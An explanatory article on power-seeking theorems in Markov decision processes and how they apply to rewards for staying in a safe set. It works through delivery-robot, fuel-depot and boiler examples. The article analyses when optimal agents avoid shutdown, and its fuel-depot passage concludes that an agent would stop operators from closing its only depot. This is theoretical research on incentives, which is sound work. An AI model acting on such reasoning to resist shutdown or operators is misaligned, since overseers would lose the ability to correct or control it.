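# Power-seeking theorems and rewards for staying in a safe set

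## What do the power-seeking theorems say, and what is a reward for staying in a safe set?

Power-seeking theorems give conditions under which most ways of assigning rewards to the states of an environment make it optimal to keep options open and, in many environments, to avoid shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the best known of them in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published in 2021. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had already conjectured that highly intelligent agents with very different goals would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Other researchers suspected that this conjecture projected human drives onto machines. Turner and colleagues instead traced the tendency to symmetries in the environment. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) counts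 most later theorems as extensions of their model, though he disputes what the theorems imply about real agents.

A reward for staying in a safe set is a simple goal in which the agent earns 1 whenever some condition holds and 0 otherwise. For example, a heating controller might earn 1 whenever the room is between 18 and 22 degrees, so it earns the same at 20 degrees as at 19. The power-seeking theorems cover every assignment of rewards to states, including this one, even though such a goal seems to leave little use for power. Their implications for it depend on exactly how "power" and "most" are defined.

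### States, policies and rewards

The theorems concern finite Markov decision processes (MDPs). A finite MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each possible next state based only on the current state and action. A policy picks one action for every state. Turner and colleagues hold the states, actions and transition rule fixed, vary the rewards, and examine which policies are optimal.

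A delivery robot in a small building will serve as the example. It has six states, and every move succeeds with certainty.

| State | Where the robot can be next | Out of the pit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dock | dock, hall | yes |
| Hall | hall, dock, slope, off | yes |
| Slope | edge | yes |
| Edge | pit | yes |
| Pit | pit | no |
| Off | off | yes |

The slope is too steep to climb, so a robot that steps onto it slides to the edge and then into the pit. The robot has two choices at the dock, four in the hall and one everywhere else, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 policies. The pit and the off state are terminal states, meaning that the robot stays there whatever it does. The off state represents the robot being shut down. The dock and the hall are not terminal, but the robot can stay in either indefinitely. Turner and colleagues use the term 1-cycle for any state in which an agent can remain, so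 the map's four 1-cycles are the dock, the hall, the pit and the off state.

A reward function R assigns a number to each state. There are two standard ways to combine rewards over an endless future when comparing policies. Discounted reward multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so the total is R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) and so on. Average reward is the long-run reward per step, so the rewards from any finite number of steps don't affect it.

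Suppose the robot earns 1 in every state except the pit, where it earns 0, and γ is 0.9. If it starts in the hall and takes the slope, its discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If it stays in the hall, its discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The average reward per step is 0 for the first policy and 1 for the second, because three rewards of 1 followed by endless zeros have a long-run average of 0. A policy is optimal when no other policy does better from any state. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the discounted total an optimal policy earns from state s.

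### The safe set and its viability kernel

The reward in that calculation is a safe-set reward, also known as an indicator reward. It is 1 in every state that satisfies a constraint and 0 in every other state. The states that satisfy the constraint form the safe set, K. For the constraint "out of the pit", K consists of the dock, the hall, the slope, the edge and the off state. A designer could instead have required that the robot be out of the pit and running, which would remove the off state from K, and that choice matters a good deal later.

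A system that is in K now may be unable to stay there. At the edge, the robot satisfies the constraint, but one step later it is in the pit whatever it does. The viability kernel of K is the set of states from which some policy can keep the system in K forever with certainty. The concept comes from viability theory, a branch of control theory. An action is viable when it keeps the system inside the kernel.

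*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a hovering spaceship that has five states. States 1, 2 and 3 form the kernel, and state 5 is the crash. State 4 is not a failure, since the ship is still flying, but it is outside the kernel because gravity near the ground is too strong for any thruster setting to save the ship.

On a finite map, we can compute the kernel by hand. We start with K and delete every state that has no action certain to lead to a state still on the list, then repeat until a round deletes nothing. For the robot, this goes as follows.

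- The list starts as dock, hall, slope, edge, off.
- In round 1 the edge drops out, since its only move leads to the pit. The slope survives, because the edge was still on the list when the round began.
- In round 2 the slope drops out, since its only move leads to the edge.
- In round 3 nothing drops out. The robot can stay put in each of the three states that remain.

The kernel is therefore the dock, the hall and the off state. The viable actions in the hall are staying, going to the dock and switching off. Stepping onto the slope is not viable.

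Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the same procedure as a recursion, Kₖ₊₁ = Kₖ ∩ Pre(Kₖ), where Pre(X) is the set of states with some action that lands in X with probability 1. After k rounds, the list holds the states from which a policy can guarantee k more safe steps. They prove, under mild continuity conditions, that the lists shrink to the viability kernel, and that the kernel is the largest part of K in which a policy can keep the system forever. On a finite map the procedure must stop, because every round except the last deletes at least one state. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, trimmed state-action pairs instead of states, for models of a running leg on a grid of 800 by 800 pairs. Trimming pairs leaves a list of all the viable actions.

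For continuous systems, *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) uses a grid over the states, and under certain technical assumptions the computed set lies inside the true kernel. In general, however, a kernel computed on a grid of finite resolution can include unsafe states, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025). The finite MDPs of the power-seeking theorems avoid this problem.

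A state belongs to the kernel only if some way of acting from it is certain to keep the robot safe. If every action in the hall carried a one-in-a-million chance of a slip onto the slope, the hall would not be in the kernel, however well the robot behaved. A single safe future is enough, so the off state, which has only one future, belongs to the kernel just as the hall does, which has several. Similarly, in Heim and colleagues' spaceship example, state 3 is viable because the ship can avoid a crash forever from there, even though it can never get back to states 1 and 2.

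### POWER

Whether a state has many futures or one is what Turner and colleagues' measure of power picks up. They start from the everyday idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The optimal value V*(s, γ) measures how well an agent at s can do for one goal, so they average it over a probability distribution of reward functions and then make two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

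Here E is the average over the distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1 and puts it on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

Suppose that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a terminal state the optimal value is R(s)/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(s) leaves γR(s)/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R(s), which averages 1/2. So the off state has a POWER of 1/2 at every discount factor. The slope and the edge also have a POWER of 1/2, because the robot has no choices there and so gets an average draw. When γ is close to 1, nearly all the value comes from the state where the robot finally settles. From the hall it can settle in any of four states (dock, hall, pit or off). The best of four uniform draws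 averages 4/5, so the hall's POWER approaches 4/5 as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues' running example is slightly richer. An agent at a start state can enter a left room, a right room or a terminal state, and it can never go back. Each room has an entrance and two further states that connect with each other. The agent can stay in either of these two states in the right room, but in the left room it can stay in only one and must leave the other at once. Under uniform rewards, each of the two states in the right room has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. The left-room state where the agent can stay has a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.61 at γ = 0.5. The terminal state has a POWER of 1/2.

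These numbers depend heavily on the distribution. If all the probability is on one reward function, the robot's own safe-set reward, the POWER of every state in the kernel is ((1 − γ)/γ) × (1/(1 − γ) − 1) = 1, so the off state has as much POWER as the hall. Turner and colleagues similarly point out that a distribution that rewards only the terminal state gives that state maximal POWER. A ranking of states by POWER therefore depends partly on which goals went into the average, and for an agent with one known goal, it need not reflect anything the agent would gain. The theorems compare each reward function with its own rearrangements so that their results do not depend on one favoured distribution.

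### Orbits, "most" and the permutation argument

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all functions, including the original, that result from permuting its rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues also define orbits for probability distributions over reward functions. A single known reward function is the special case in which one function has probability 1.

Their Definition 6.5 defines "most". One option beats another for most reward functions when, in every orbit, the first is strictly better under at least as many reward functions as the second is. They compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit. Reward functions under which the two options tie count for neither.

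This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of the word. An exact half is enough, and an orbit in which the two options tie under every member also satisfies the definition, because 0 is at least 0. The definition does imply that the favoured option is at least as good as the other under at least half of the members of each orbit.

The reasoning behind the theorems is a counting argument, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give the clearest small version of it. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach either of two fruits. Treat these three outcomes as the only terminal states, and give them utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The orbit has six members:

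| Ghost | First fruit | Second fruit | Best outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | first fruit |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | second fruit |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | first fruit |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | second fruit |

If the ghost is best in a row, swapping its utility with that of the first fruit gives another row in the same orbit, where the first fruit is best. Repeating the swap restores the original row, so two different ghost rows can never produce the same fruit row. So there are at least as many fruit rows as ghost rows, which is all that "most" requires.

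A swap with the second fruit also works and gives different rows. Each ghost row is therefore matched with two fruit rows of its own, so fruit rows outnumber ghost rows four to two. Turner and Tadepalli prove the general version. If n different permutations each reverse the choice, and their results never coincide, then at least n times as many members of the orbit favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller one. The 2021 definition is the case n = 1. They call a decision procedure retargetable if permuting its parameters can change its choice in this way, whether or not the procedure is optimal.

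Every row of the table has one best outcome because the three utilities differ. A safe-set reward has only two values, so several outcomes can tie for best, and a row with such a tie counts for neither side.

### Results for every discount factor

Two main results in the 2021 paper hold for any γ from 0 to 1. Both use the idea that one set of futures can contain a copy of another. A future here is a record of how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. The futures from s contain a copy of those from s′ if swapping state labels in pairs can turn every future available at s′ into one available at s.

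Proposition 6.6 shows that a state s has more POWER than a state s′ for most distributions of bounded rewards if the futures from s contain a copy of those from s′. The copy may leave out any future of s′ that is not uniquely optimal for any reward function. If s also offers another future that can be uniquely optimal, the reverse claim is false at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. In the robot example, swapping the labels "off" and "hall" turns the off state's only future, staying off forever, into staying in the hall forever. A robot in the hall can do this, and it has other futures too. The hall therefore has more POWER than the off state for most distributions, whatever the discount factor.

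Proposition 6.9 compares two actions at the same state. Suppose the futures that begin with action a contain a copy of those that begin with action a′. If the agent cannot return to its present state after a′, then a leads to more POWER for most reward distributions. The conclusion that a is more often optimal also requires that the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only through those two actions. As before, if a has strictly more futures, the reverse claim does not hold.

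The two rooms meet the second condition because neither has a way back, so going right is optimal for most reward functions when the alternative is going left. The robot's map doesn't meet it when we compare going to the dock with switching off. Going to the dock leads to more POWER, by the first part, because the robot can't come back from the off state. But the robot can reach the slope either directly from the hall or by going to the dock and back first. The condition for optimality therefore fails, and we can't use Proposition 6.9 to conclude which of the two actions is more often optimal. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries that these propositions require as hard to satisfy.

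An action that leads to a state with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal, so the POWER half of the proposition can't substitute for a claim about which action is likely to be optimal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Under uniform rewards, in the limit as γ goes to 1, the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

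### Results for average reward

When only average reward counts, the conditions become much easier to meet, because the route to a destination no longer matters. A policy matters only through the share of time it spends in each state in the long run, which Turner and colleagues call a recurrent state distribution. The robot in the hall has one such distribution if it settles at the dock, another if it settles in the pit, and a third if it alternates forever between dock and hall.

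Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run patterns. If one set contains a copy of the other, and the two sets share no states with any remaining pattern that could be uniquely best, then for most reward functions a policy with the highest average reward ends up in the larger set. The theorem is about where the agent ends up, and the actions that take it there can be almost anything.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to single states. If an agent can reach at least two different 1-cycles (states it can stay in forever), then for most reward functions, policies that maximise average reward do not end up in any particular one of them. If the agent can also reach a third, the reverse claim, that such policies do end up in that particular 1-cycle for most reward functions, is false. The agent may still pass through that state. For example, a cleaning robot that tends not to idle forever in the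 centre of a room may cross the centre every day.

For terminal states this distinction disappears, since entering one means staying there. Turner and colleagues use this to draw a conclusion about shutdown: if an off state is terminal and the agent can reach other 1-cycles, policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid the off state. Their example is again Pac-Man, this time the full game. Moving into the ghost leads to one "game over" state, while the other moves leave thousands of long-run patterns open, so most reward functions favour survival even though few of them resemble the game's actual score. The delivery robot also meets the conditions, since the off state is only one of the four 1-cycles it can reach from the hall.

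These results carry over only partly to an agent that discounts future reward. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave to future work a similar extension of the claim that avoiding shutdown is *optimal*. If an environment has the symmetries of Proposition 6.9, as the two rooms do, avoiding the off state is optimal for most reward functions at any discount factor. Without those symmetries, the shutdown result applies only to average reward.

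### Safe-set rewards fall within the scope

None of these results restricts the form of the reward function, except that the propositions about POWER require bounded rewards, and a reward of 0 or 1 is bounded. The results about optimality allow any vector of rewards. Turner and colleagues stress that these results also apply to a single reward function that the designer knows exactly, not just to uncertainty over many. One of their examples is a safe-set reward that gives 1 to two connected states in the left room and 0 to every other state, so the left room is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the right room is worth 0. Swapping the labels of the two rooms swaps these values.

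The orbit of a safe-set reward contains the indicator reward of every set of states with the same size as K, because permuting a list of ones and zeros moves the ones around without changing their number. If k of the n states are safe, the orbit has "n choose k" members. Five of the robot's six states are safe, so the orbit has six members, one for each state that could be the forbidden one.

The transition rule stays fixed when the labels move, so these six rewards give the robot different problems. If the pit is forbidden, the kernel has three states, as computed above. If the edge is forbidden, the slope drops out too, and the kernel has four states: dock, hall, pit and off. If the dock, the hall, the slope or the off state is forbidden, all five permitted states stay in the kernel. The pit counts as safe in every case except the original one, and "never be at the dock" has the same weight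 in the count as "never be in the pit". Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers are more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, and later objections develop this point.

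## What does an optimal agent do when nothing disturbs it?

An orbit covers a family of rewards, but when we know an agent's specific safe-set reward, we can work out the optimal policies directly. If the agent starts in the viability kernel, a policy is optimal exactly when it never leaves the safe set K, regardless of whether it gains or gives up power along the way.

### Why all viable policies tie

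An agent starts from a state in the kernel, with γ strictly between 0 and 1. It earns at most 1 per step, so its discounted total under any policy is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

- If the policy never leaves K, it earns 1 at every step and reaches this maximum. By the definition of the kernel, at least one such policy exists, so the optimal value is 1/(1 − γ).
- If the policy is outside K at step t, it loses γᵗ. It can't make up the loss later, because no step pays more than 1. Its total is therefore below the maximum.

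So a policy attains the best value exactly when it never leaves K. This also holds when moves are random, because the loss at step t is then γᵗ times the probability of being outside K, and only a policy that is certain to stay in K avoids any loss.

It also follows that the optimal actions are the viable ones. An agent that leaves the kernel can no longer be sure of staying in K, so a policy is certain to stay in K only if every action it takes is viable. Conversely, an agent that takes only viable actions stays in the kernel, which is part of K. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) similarly note in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* that choosing only viable actions is necessary and sufficient for a safe policy.

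For the delivery robot with γ = 0.9, staying in the hall, going to the dock and switching off are each worth 10, while stepping onto the slope is worth 2.71. Six of the robot's eight policies are therefore optimal. A robot that patrols for a thousand steps and then switches itself off also earns 10.

The loss from leaving K can be very small. With γ = 0.9, a policy that leaves K for good after 100 safe steps earns about 0.0003 less than the 10 it would earn by staying. An exactly optimal agent still stays in K, because leaving brings no reward to offset the loss.

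Control theorists have used close relatives of this result to compute viability kernels. *A Dynamic Programming Approach to Viability Problems* (Coquelin, Martin and Munos, 2007) assigns each state the value γ^τ, where τ is the longest time the system can remain in K. The value is 0 exactly on the kernel, where τ is infinite. If leaving K is permanent, staying for n steps gives a total safe-set reward of (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), so maximising that reward is the same as minimising γⁿ. One of the paper's test cases is a wastewater tank in which bacteria turn organic waste into methane. If too much fatty acid builds up, the tank turns acidic and the bacteria die. Every state from which an operator can prevent this forever has value 0, however much methane the tank is producing.

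*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that maximising a task reward while never failing is equivalent to solving an ordinary MDP that contains only the states in the kernel and the viable actions. In this setting, the task reward ranks the viable policies. A safe-set reward is 1 in every state of the smaller MDP, so every viable policy gets the same return.

### POWER for the agent's own goal

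The states in the kernel also tie on POWER. When the distribution contains only the robot's safe-set reward, each of them has a POWER of 1, as calculated earlier. No state could have more, because Turner and colleagues prove that POWER never exceeds the highest reward on the map, averaged over the distribution.

If the agent is in a state in K and can stay safe for at most n more steps before failing for good, the formula gives 1 − γⁿ. The optimal value minus the current reward is γ + γ² + … + γⁿ, which equals γ(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves 1 − γⁿ. The table compares this measure, at γ = 0.9, with POWER under uniform random rewards as γ approaches 1.

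| State | Viable actions | POWER, uniform rewards | POWER, own reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall | 3 | 4/5 | 1 |
| Dock | 2 | 4/5 | 1 |
| Off | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Slope | 0 | 1/2 | 0.1 |
| Edge | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pit | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The off state ranks below the hall and level with the pit under uniform rewards, but level with the hall and far above the pit under the robot's own reward.

The number of viable actions is a rough measure of power. Heim and colleagues use it to measure safety, and suggest keeping a system in states with several viable actions when engineers expect disturbances. In their spaceship example, state 3 has only one viable action, but a safe-set reward gives it the same value as the other two viable states.

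### When the agent strictly needs power

Only viable actions are tied, so an agent has a strict reason to gain or keep power when every alternative would take it out of the kernel. For example, suppose an agent runs a generator that burns one unit of fuel per step. The tank holds five units, and K is "fuel above zero". If the tank runs dry, the generator stops for good.

The agent starts with a full tank and one fuel depot. At each step it can refill from a depot, which leaves the tank full at the next step. It can instead wait, buy a second depot or sell a depot, each of which uses one unit of fuel. An agent with no depots can't buy one. With γ = 0.9 and a full tank, the options have the following values if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

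| Depots now | Action | Situation at the next step | Discounted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | refill | 5 units, 1 depot | 10 |
| 1 | wait | 4 units, 1 depot | 10 |
| 1 | buy another | 4 units, 2 depots | 10 |
| 1 | sell it | 4 units, no depot | 4.10 |
| 2 | sell one | 4 units, 1 depot | 10 |

If the agent sells its only depot, it gets five safe steps, worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 ≈ 4.10, and then its tank is empty. The second depot adds no reward, because one depot already lets the agent refill forever. If the reward were instead 1 per step for each depot held, the agent would get 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 by buying the second depot at once and 10 by never buying it.

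With one unit of fuel left and one depot, refilling is the agent's only viable action, because any other action empties the tank. With two or more units left, it can refill now or later.

In this example, an optimal agent has a strict reason to resist losing its only depot. If its operators wanted to close the depot and it could stop them, every optimal policy would stop them. Even this modest goal gives the agent an incentive to keep control of resources, but only those it needs to stay in K. The agent would be indifferent to losing a second depot, at least while nothing threatens the first, though this changes when hazards are introduced later.

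An agent may also have to acquire power that it doesn't have. Suppose it starts with five units and no depot, but can buy one. It can wait for three steps, but must buy once it is down to two units. Buying then leaves one unit, which is just enough to keep the generator running until it refills. If it waited another step, it would have too little fuel to complete the purchase. Every optimal policy therefore buys the depot at some point, even though buying is not strictly better than waiting at any of the first three steps. We have to look at whole policies to find out whether a goal requires some kind of power, because acquiring it may be no better than waiting at a given step even when the agent will eventually need it.

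Coquelin and colleagues describe two kinds of controller from viability theory that handle such a choice differently. A heavy controller keeps its control constant until the system reaches the boundary of the kernel. A timorous controller changes course earlier, at a fixed safety distance from the boundary, and picks the control that takes the system furthest from it. In the fuel problem, a heavy controller would buy the depot at the last safe moment and a timorous one would buy it sooner. Both earn 10, so the choice between them must depend on something other than the reward, which the next section discusses.

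### Outside the kernel

An agent outside the kernel can no longer earn the maximum, so its options usually differ in value. If leaving K is permanent, an optimal agent delays leaving as long as possible.

On a finite map where every move is certain, the agent can spend at most m steps in K before it leaves, where m is the number of states in K but outside the kernel. A longer stay would visit one of these states twice, and the agent could then repeat that loop forever, which would put the state in the kernel. The robot's map has two such states, the slope and the edge, and a robot on the slope gets exactly two safe steps.

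The agent that has sold its only depot always does better with more fuel, provided its tank can hold it, while an agent with a working depot and fuel in the tank gains nothing from an extra unit. With k units left, the agent without a depot can expect k safe steps, and one more unit would add γᵏ to its total. At γ = 0.9, the extra unit adds about 0.59 if the agent has five units and about 0.005 if it has fifty. The gain shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero.

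If the agent can return to K, it may have to choose between staying in K a little longer and leaving now to come back for good. Suppose the heating controller from the introduction has a failing boiler. If it keeps the boiler running, the room stays between 18 and 22 degrees for three more steps and is then too cold forever. If it shuts the boiler down for repair, the room is too cold for two steps and then stays in range.

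- Running on is worth 1 + γ + γ² + γ³.
- Repairing is worth 1 + γ³/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, continuing to run the boiler is worth 3.44 and repairing it is worth 8.29. With γ = 0.5, the values are 1.875 and 1.25. The two options are worth the same when γ² + γ³ = 1, at a γ of about 0.755. An optimal controller therefore accepts a short violation to regain lasting control if γ is above this threshold, and runs the boiler until it breaks if γ is below it. Inside the kernel, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal.

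How much this matters depends on how wide K is. Massiani and colleagues' *Safe Value Functions* uses a simplified satellite that earns 1 at a single equilibrium point and 0 everywhere else. We can treat this as a safe-set reward with only one state in K. The satellite nearly always starts outside K, and it does better the sooner it arrives. If it can reach the point in k steps and stay there, its optimal value is γᵏ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, arriving in four steps instead of five raises the value from 5.90 to 6.56, so a stronger thruster would be worth having. A very narrow safe set is in effect a target to reach, and the tie does not apply to an agent that is still on its way there.

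The tie also depends on the reward and the constraint using the same set. In another version of the satellite example, Massiani and colleagues reward the satellite for being within 1 unit of the desired distance from the planet, whatever its velocity, but define failure as crashing or drifting out of radio range. With a penalty of 1 for failing, some doomed states still had a higher value than some safe ones. They needed a penalty of 111 to make the optimal policies safe everywhere. When K is also the constraint, no penalty is necessary, because every state in the kernel has a value of 1/(1 − γ) and every other state has less.

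### Three ways to score time in K

So far the agent has maximised discounted time in K. It could instead maximise the average reward, which is the long-run share of time it spends in K, or the probability that it never leaves K. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) defines the highest achievable value of this probability by working backwards in time, using indicator functions to mark the permitted states. Without randomness, the agent either leaves K or doesn't, so the probability is 0 or 1.

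To compare the three objectives, we can add a ladder from the pit to the dock, so that a robot in the pit climbs out at the next step. The kernel is still the dock, the hall and the off state, since a robot on the slope can't avoid falling into the pit. The table shows four policies for a robot that starts in the hall, with γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Discounted time in K | Average time in K | Probability of never leaving K |
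| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in the hall | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Slide into the pit, climb out, stay at the dock | 9.27 | 1 | 0 |
| Slide, climb out, return to the hall, repeat | 8.22 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the third policy, the robot spends one step in the pit, at step 3, which lowers its discounted return by 0.9³ = 0.729. Its average reward is still 1, and would still be 1 if it spent a million steps in the pit, as long as it eventually got out and stayed out.

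From a state in the kernel, the policies that maximise discounted time in K are those that never leave it, and the same policies maximise the probability of never leaving K. They also maximise average time in K, but so may other policies that leave K for a while. On the map with the ladder, six of the eight policies maximise both discounted and average reward. A seventh, which slides into the pit once, maximises average reward but not discounted reward.

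This difference persists however patient the agent is. Turner and colleagues define the optimal policies at γ = 1 as the limit of the optimal policies as γ approaches 1, and define average-optimal policies separately. For the robot with the ladder, the limit contains only the six policies that stay in K, because the seventh is suboptimal at every γ between 0 and 1.

Outside the kernel, the three objectives can rank policies differently. The probability of never leaving K is 0 for every policy, so a "never leave" objective gives the agent no reason to limit the damage. In the failing boiler example, both options score 0 on this objective. The repair has the higher average reward because the room eventually stays in range forever, but it has the higher discounted reward only if γ is high enough.

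Viability theory offers another objective that does count temporary violations. In the time crisis problem, a controller minimises the total time spent outside K, without discounting. *Second-order analysis for the time crisis problem* (Bayen and Pfeiffer, 2019) analyses this problem for systems in continuous time. Repairing the boiler means two steps outside K, while running it until it breaks means infinitely many. The timing of a violation makes no difference. Under discounting, an unavoidable one-step violation reduces the return by 0.9 at step 1 but only about 0.12 at step 20, so the agent has a reason to postpone it.

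The comparison limits what we can conclude from the average-reward theorems, including the result that agents tend to avoid shutdown. For a safe-set reward, those theorems apply to an agent that may break the constraint any finite number of times. This goal is weaker than never breaking the constraint, and it can require less power. Suppose K is "the lights are on", the grid will go down for two steps at a known time, and only a backup generator can cover the gap. An agent that must never leave K has to get the generator. An agent that maximises average reward does equally well with or without it, and the theorems' definition of "most" excludes ties.

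## What decides between actions that are equally safe?

Inside the viability kernel, every viable action is optimal for a safe-set reward, so something other than the reward must determine the agent's choice. The theorems don't show which action the agent will take, because Turner and colleagues count an action as optimal if at least one optimal policy takes it. For the delivery robot's own reward, staying in the hall, going to the dock and switching off are all optimal with probability 1. Whether the robot keeps its options open depends on how it breaks ties, and different tie-breaking rules favor different actions.

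Ties can make up most of an orbit. Suppose an agent can either switch off or continue, and continuing gives it access to nine other end states. Reward depends only on whether the end state is safe, and nine of the ten end states, including off, are safe. Permuting the rewards among the end states gives an orbit of ten reward functions, each with a different forbidden end state. Continuing is strictly better when off is forbidden, and the two actions tie in the other nine cases. Switching off is never strictly better, so continuing counts as better for "most" reward functions because of a single case, while the tie-breaking rule decides the other nine.

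### Random choice and fixed orders

An agent that breaks ties at random could draw from the nine safe end states, and would then choose "off" 1 time in 9. If it instead drew between its first moves, "off" and "continue", it would choose "off" half the time. If a designer replaced "continue" with nine separate moves, one for each of the other end states, eight of them would be viable. An agent drawing from the nine viable first moves, including "off", would again choose "off" 1 time in 9. The probability of choosing "off" therefore depends on how the designer divides behaviour into actions, even though the end states are the same.

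Turner and Tadepalli's examples of retargetable procedures include choosing at random among outcomes and choosing at random among actions. In their Pac-Man example, an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random avoids the ghost two times in three. If it picked between left and right at random, it would avoid the ghost only half the time. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, another Atari game, they consider picking at random among five opening actions, each with probability 1/5.

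The delivery robot's chance of switching off also depends on how often it draws at random. If it draws one of its six optimal policies and sticks to it, it switches off with probability 1/3, because two of the six switch off in the hall. If it draws a new viable action at every step, it eventually switches off with probability 1, because off is the only state in the kernel that it can't leave. Let H and D be the expected number of steps until the robot is off, starting from the hall and the dock respectively.

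- From the hall it stays, goes to the dock or switches off, each with probability 1/3, so H = 1 + H/3 + D/3.
- From the dock it stays or goes to the hall, each with probability 1/2, so D = 1 + D/2 + H/2, which gives D = H + 2.
- Substituting for D gives H = 5.

So this robot lasts five steps on average. Repeated random choice pushes an agent toward any safe state that has no exit.

The same rule pushes the agent with the generator toward owning more depots. With two or more depots, it is as likely to buy one as to sell one. With one depot, it can still buy, but selling isn't viable. The number of depots therefore never falls below one, and the average keeps growing.

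A program may instead break ties by a fixed order, for example by taking the first optimal action in a list. The agent with ten end states then switches off in nine of the ten members of the orbit if "off" comes first, and in none of them if "continue" comes first. Turner and Tadepalli give a related example of a procedure that isn't retargetable, which takes the same action whatever its parameters. We can't infer which action a programmer put first from the "most" result for optimal policies.

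### A second reward for a task

Designers usually want a system to perform a task as well as stay safe, so they add a reward for the task. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues asked when an agent that maximises a task reward minus a penalty for failure will behave safely. They proved that a finite penalty is enough if there is an upper limit on how long a system outside the kernel can go before failing. With any penalty above some threshold, every optimal controller that starts in the kernel avoids failure and performs the task as well as any safe controller can.

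The proof compares values inside and outside the kernel. If failure must come within T steps of leaving the kernel, a penalty p lowers the value of leaving by at least γᵀp, so increasing p can make that value arbitrarily low. The value inside the kernel cannot fall below what a safe controller earns, so leaving is never worthwhile when p is large enough.

The required penalty can be large if failure is slow. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot earns −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it earns 0. If it drives off the near edge, it earns 1 per unit of time while it falls, and then breaks. Suppose the robot needs five units of time to cross the shelf, and the weight of future reward shrinks by a factor of e per unit of time. By their formula, the penalty must exceed about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time, and about 39 if it takes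 three.

The task reward has to rank the viable policies, because a penalty alone gives them all the same value. If the task reward is 0 everywhere, any positive penalty makes optimal control safe, but every viable policy has a value of 0. Suppose the delivery robot earns its safe-set reward plus 0.1 for each step at the dock. With γ = 0.9, going to the dock and staying there is worth 10.9, while staying in the hall or switching off is worth 10. If the extra 0.1 is for being off instead, switching off is worth 10.9. A bonus of 0.001 would rank the viable policies in the same order, because they all earn the same safe-set reward.

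The power-seeking theorems apply to this second reward because the task is an ordinary MDP inside the kernel. (Turner and colleagues assume that every state has the same set of actions, which we can satisfy by replacing each unviable action with a duplicate of a viable one.) The robot can remain in three states of its kernel: the dock, the hall and off. If their task rewards are 2, 1 and 0 in some order, off has the highest average reward in two of the six orders, and the robot does better by avoiding it in the other four. If the kernel had 99 states besides off in which the robot could remain, off would be best in only 1% of orders.

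So a task reward can restore the pressure to keep options open that the safe-set reward lacked, but only within the kernel. The constraint can weaken this pressure by removing options. Off is best in a third of orders within the kernel, compared with a quarter on the robot's full map, which includes the pit. But real tasks are not random draws from an orbit. A robot rewarded for each parcel it delivers can't earn that reward while off, so every optimal policy keeps it running.

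Massiani and colleagues' guarantee covers deterministic systems and a constraint that allows no risk. If designers allow a small risk, the penalty can create a new tie. In one of their examples, an agent can stay safe and earn nothing, or take an unsafe action that earns 1. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01, so the best permitted policy takes the unsafe action with probability 0.1. A penalty of 10 exactly cancels the gain from the unsafe action, so every probability from 0 to 1 is optimal, including 0.1. With a lower penalty the agent always takes the unsafe action, and with a higher one it never does.

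### An entropy bonus

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms add a bonus for acting unpredictably, mainly so that the agent explores. At each step, the bonus is α times the entropy of the agent's choice, where α is a positive number called the temperature. The entropy is 0 if the agent is certain to take one particular action, and ln n if it chooses between n equally likely actions. If the agent may take only viable actions, its entropy in a state with n viable actions is at most ln n, so states with fewer viable actions have a smaller maximum bonus.

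A fork shows how strong the effect can be. One branch leads to a state with one viable action, and the other to a state with two. In both states, every viable action keeps the agent there. The safe-set reward is 1 everywhere, and γ is 0.9.

- On the first branch, the agent has no choice and the entropy is always 0.
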